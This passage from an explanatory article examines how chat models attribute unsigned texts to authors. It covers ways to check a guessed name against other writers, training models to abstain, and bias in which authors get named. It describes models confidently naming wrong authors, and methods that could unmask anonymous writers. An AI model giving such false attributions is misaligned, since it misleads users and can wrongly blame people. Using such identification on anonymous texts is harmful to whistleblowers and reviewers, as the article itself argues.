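The check fails because the ratings that predicted accuracy were ratings of the true author. Someone with an unsigned text doesn't know who that is, so they can only get a rating for the author the model guessed. If a model wrongly names George Orwell, it will also give Orwell a high familiarity rating, and the wrong name will pass. In the made-up genre where a model credits nearly all of 10,000 essays to one famous essayist, all those answers would pass and about 98% would be wrong.

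The check would also reject correct names, because Argon recognised many Reddit users whom it had rated as unfamiliar. A low rating is still a reason for doubt and can help catch invented people, such as the non-existent co-authors that models may add to scientific papers. A high rating is not a reason to trust a name.

The rating is more useful when the user suggests the candidate. If the editor's niece asks whether Quint wrote the canal essay and the model knows nothing about Quint, its failure to recognise Quint's style is no evidence either way. The model should say that it doesn't know Quint instead of answering "no".

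Even a high rating doesn't show that the model knows how a person writes. Opus 5.5 wrote imitations of Reddit users and then tried to name the user each one was based on. Among the 166 familiar accounts that it had identified from real comments, it named the right user from at least one of two imitations for 74. It rarely succeeded with familiar accounts that it had failed to identify from real comments. Asking a model to imitate someone may therefore be a better test of whether it knows their style than asking for a rating. But a model could probably produce a recognizable imitation of Orwell, so this test probably wouldn't stop it from wrongly naming him.

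### Comparing the guess with other writers

A better check would compare the person the model named with other people who might have written the text. The impostors method does this with counts of words or characters, and a language model could do it with probabilities.

Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) provide a starting point in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*. For each candidate, they gave a model a sample of that person's writing, then the words "Here is the text from the same author:", then the questioned text. They added up the log probabilities the model gave to the questioned text's tokens and chose the candidate with the highest total. Every candidate had the same prior, regardless of fame.

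Given ten candidates and one writing sample from each, the base model Llama-3-70B picked the right film reviewer in 85% of 100 tests and the right blogger in 82% of another 100. When the researchers asked the chat version who the author was, it was right only 31% and 22% of the time. When they used the chat version's probabilities instead, it was right 79% of the time on both collections, slightly worse than the base model. So a chat model's answer can be much less accurate than a guess based on its own probabilities.

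In the study, the true author was always one of the candidates. If the true author is missing, a wrong candidate can still get a high probability. For example, one film review had a log probability of −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. The difference is 6.10, so the review was e^6.10, or about 450, times as probable after the first sample. If these two reviewers were the only candidates, the first would get a probability of 99.8%, even if a third person had written the review.

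*LambdaG*, the method in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), adds the missing comparison. It uses one model of the candidate's grammar, G_A, and 100 models, G_1 to G_100, of the grammar of a reference population. Each token t in the questioned text gets the score

λ(t) = (1/100) × Σ log [P(t | earlier tokens; G_A) / P(t | earlier tokens; G_j)]

The top of the fraction measures how well the token fits the candidate, and the bottom measures how well it fits other people. A phrase that Quint might write, but anybody else might too, scores near zero. Before the total for a text can reliably measure the strength of the evidence, researchers have to calibrate it on texts whose authors are known, for example with logistic regression.

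The choice of reference writers also matters. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes a version of the impostors method that favours impostors whose writing is most similar to the candidate's, with a score that depends on where the candidate ranks among them. A famous essayist would then have to match the text more closely than writers with a similar style, which is a fair test when the model may have named the essayist because the text really does resemble their work.

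These ideas could be combined to check a chat model's guess:

1. Ask the model for its best guess and treat that person as a candidate.
2. Collect signed writing by the candidate and by about 100 other people who write in the same genre on similar subjects.
3. Measure the log probability of the questioned text after each person's sample, using samples of the same length.
4. Name the candidate only if they beat the others by a large enough margin. Set that margin beforehand on texts whose authors are known.

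The table shows invented results for two texts that a chatbot has attributed to Orwell.

| | Canal essay | Unsigned essay that Orwell did write |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability after Orwell's sample | −2,400 | −2,350 |
| Average after the 100 other samples | −2,406 | −2,405 |
| Highest after any other sample | −2,391 | −2,388 |
| Writers who beat Orwell | 18 | 0 |

On the canal essay, 18 of the other writers score higher than Orwell, although he beats the average by 6, which alone would suggest odds of about 400 to 1 in his favour. The best of them beats him by 9, so the essay is about 8,100 times as probable after that writer's sample as after Orwell's. We average the likelihoods of all 100 writers to get the likelihood for "someone else", and that one writer makes it at least 81 times Orwell's, before we consider any priors. The system should therefore reject Orwell and, unless another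 candidate passes the test, say that the author is unknown.

No published study appears to have tested this combination. Hu and colleagues never removed the true author from the list, so nobody knows how large the margin would have to be. Researchers would also have to set the margin using names that a chat model had guessed, because those authors' writing will tend to resemble the text more than that of randomly chosen candidates. A sample on the same subject as the questioned text could raise the probability the model gives that text, even if different people wrote the two. And a model that has memorised much of Orwell might predict his style from a short sample better than an obscure writer's, so fame could again affect the comparison.

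The check also needs the probability of every token in the questioned text, which a chat window doesn't show. Hu and colleagues used open models for this or a similar practical reason, and tested the GPT models only by asking them questions. A company could build the check into its chatbot, or a user could check a chatbot's guess with a separate open model.

### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

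Developers could instead train a model to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models under a range of penalties for wrong answers, so that a model learns to answer only when it is more confident if the penalty is higher.

Terven and colleagues tested whether such training works better than a separate program that checks the answers. They used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and short factual questions. To build the checker, they had the model answer each of 2,000 questions four times, then trained a copy of the model to predict which answers were right. They used another 500 questions to adjust the predicted probabilities. The system then showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right was above the required threshold.

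The table shows results per 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Original model's own confidence, after calibration | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Best version trained with rewards | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Separate checker | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Telling the model the threshold was not enough, since it still gave 34 wrong answers. The separate checker gave about ten more right answers than the calibrated filter and no more wrong ones. Training with rewards took 12 runs and nearly 24 hours of computing, while the checker took 3 runs and 2 hours. The results of reward training varied too much between runs to show that any of the changes tested helped consistently.

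The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of them abstains, a penalty for answering lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn from that penalty only if it sometimes abstains. A model that always names somebody may therefore need examples of abstention before rewards can teach it when to abstain.

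The checker, trained only on TriviaQA, did worse on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. It still scored higher than the calibrated filter, but every method scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. A checker trained on novels might likewise fail on forum comments.

Nobody appears to have trained a current model to abstain specifically on authorship. A separate checker seems more promising, because it only has to judge whether a guess is right. Its training data would need many texts by people the model can't recognise. If most were by well-known novelists, the checker could learn that famous names are usually right.

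### What an honest answer would look like

Suppose someone pastes in the canal essay, and the model finds a vague likeness to Orwell but does not recognise the author. It could reply:

> I don't know who wrote this essay. Its plain sentences and impatience with officials resemble some of George Orwell's essays, but many people write like this, so I have no good reason to think that he wrote it. There is a more than 90% chance that the author is someone I haven't considered. If you have a list of the magazine's contributors and signed work by each, I can compare the essay with that work.

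The reply treats "resembles Orwell" and "written by Orwell" as separate claims. A measure such as Burrows' Delta could check the first.

The probability should come from the model's record on similar texts. About 93% of Fable 5.2's answers with a stated confidence below 25% were wrong, so "more than 90%" would be a reasonable figure for a text like those. For an essay by an obscure writer, that figure would probably be too low. A model without such a record should say that it can't give a reliable figure.

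When the model has a list of candidates, its answer also depends on how complete the list is. In the earlier calculation based on Erlygin and Zaytsev's method, there was an even chance that the author was missing from the account book, and Quint's probability was 33%. If that chance were only 10%, Quint's probability would be 60% for the same essay. The user may know more about the account book than the model does, so the model should state its assumption or ask.

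When the evidence is strong, the model should name the author and explain why. Fable 5.2, for example, attributed "Lost Child" to Joyce Carol Oates with a stated confidence of 93%. When the evidence is weaker, the model could describe the likely author without naming anyone, for example as a specialist in research on wellbeing.

Saying that a text resembles someone's writing can harm that person. A comparison to Orwell does him no damage, but a manager who pastes in an anonymous complaint may treat "this resembles your colleague's emails" as an accusation. A model should leave out the resemblance when it could hurt somebody and there is no good evidence that they wrote the text.

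### What silence costs

A model that abstains more often will withhold some right names. For every 100 texts, Fable 5.2 with the 25% threshold would withhold about 5 right names and avoid about 70 wrong answers, or 13 wrong answers avoided for each right name withheld. This seems a good trade for most purposes.

Some groups of authors may lose more credit than others. Berman and colleagues tested how often models leave out an author's name when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They gave each model a quotation and asked it to summarise in one sentence the context in which the author wrote it. The table shows how often three of the models named nobody, for groups of authors matched by fame.

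| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 67% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26% | 36% | 36% | 40% |

On average, the 11 models omitted white men about 10 percentage points less often than white women and Black men, and 15 points less often than Black women. In one case, GPT-5.1 correctly named Alice Walker when asked who wrote a quotation, but left her out when asked about its context.

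Some of this gap must reflect what the models can recall, since they also identify white men's quotations more accurately when asked directly. Berman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the right author's name in the prompt, along with four similar quotations and their authors. GPT-5.1 then failed to give the right name for only 4% to 5% of quotations in each of the four groups. The gap remained in some other models, including Llama 4 Maverick, which missed 15% of white men's quotations and 26% of Black women's.

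These were requests for context, so leaving out the author was not necessarily a mistake. The results don't show how often models would abstain when asked to identify an author. But if a model is less confident when naming Black women than when naming equally famous white men, a single confidence threshold will remove more of the Black women's names. Developers who add a threshold should measure how many correct names it removes for each group.

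A wrong name can deny the real author credit. It can also lead people to blame someone for a complaint or hostile review they didn't write. The person asking may have no way to discover the mistake.

Correctly naming an author can also cause harm. Desai and colleagues warn that identification could expose whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, and could let authors retaliate against reviewers who rejected their papers. Better calibration makes this harm worse, because the person asking can tell which names to trust. A confidence threshold protects people from false attribution, but it does not protect an anonymous writer whom the model can confidently identify.

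To protect people who write anonymously or in confidence, a model would have to withhold some names it is confident about. Saying "I don't know" in those cases would be dishonest. But if the model says "I won't name the author" only when it has recognised someone, that reply reveals that the author is recognisable. A safer policy is to decline to identify the author of any text of this kind, such as an anonymous complaint or a confidential review, whether or not the model recognises the writer.
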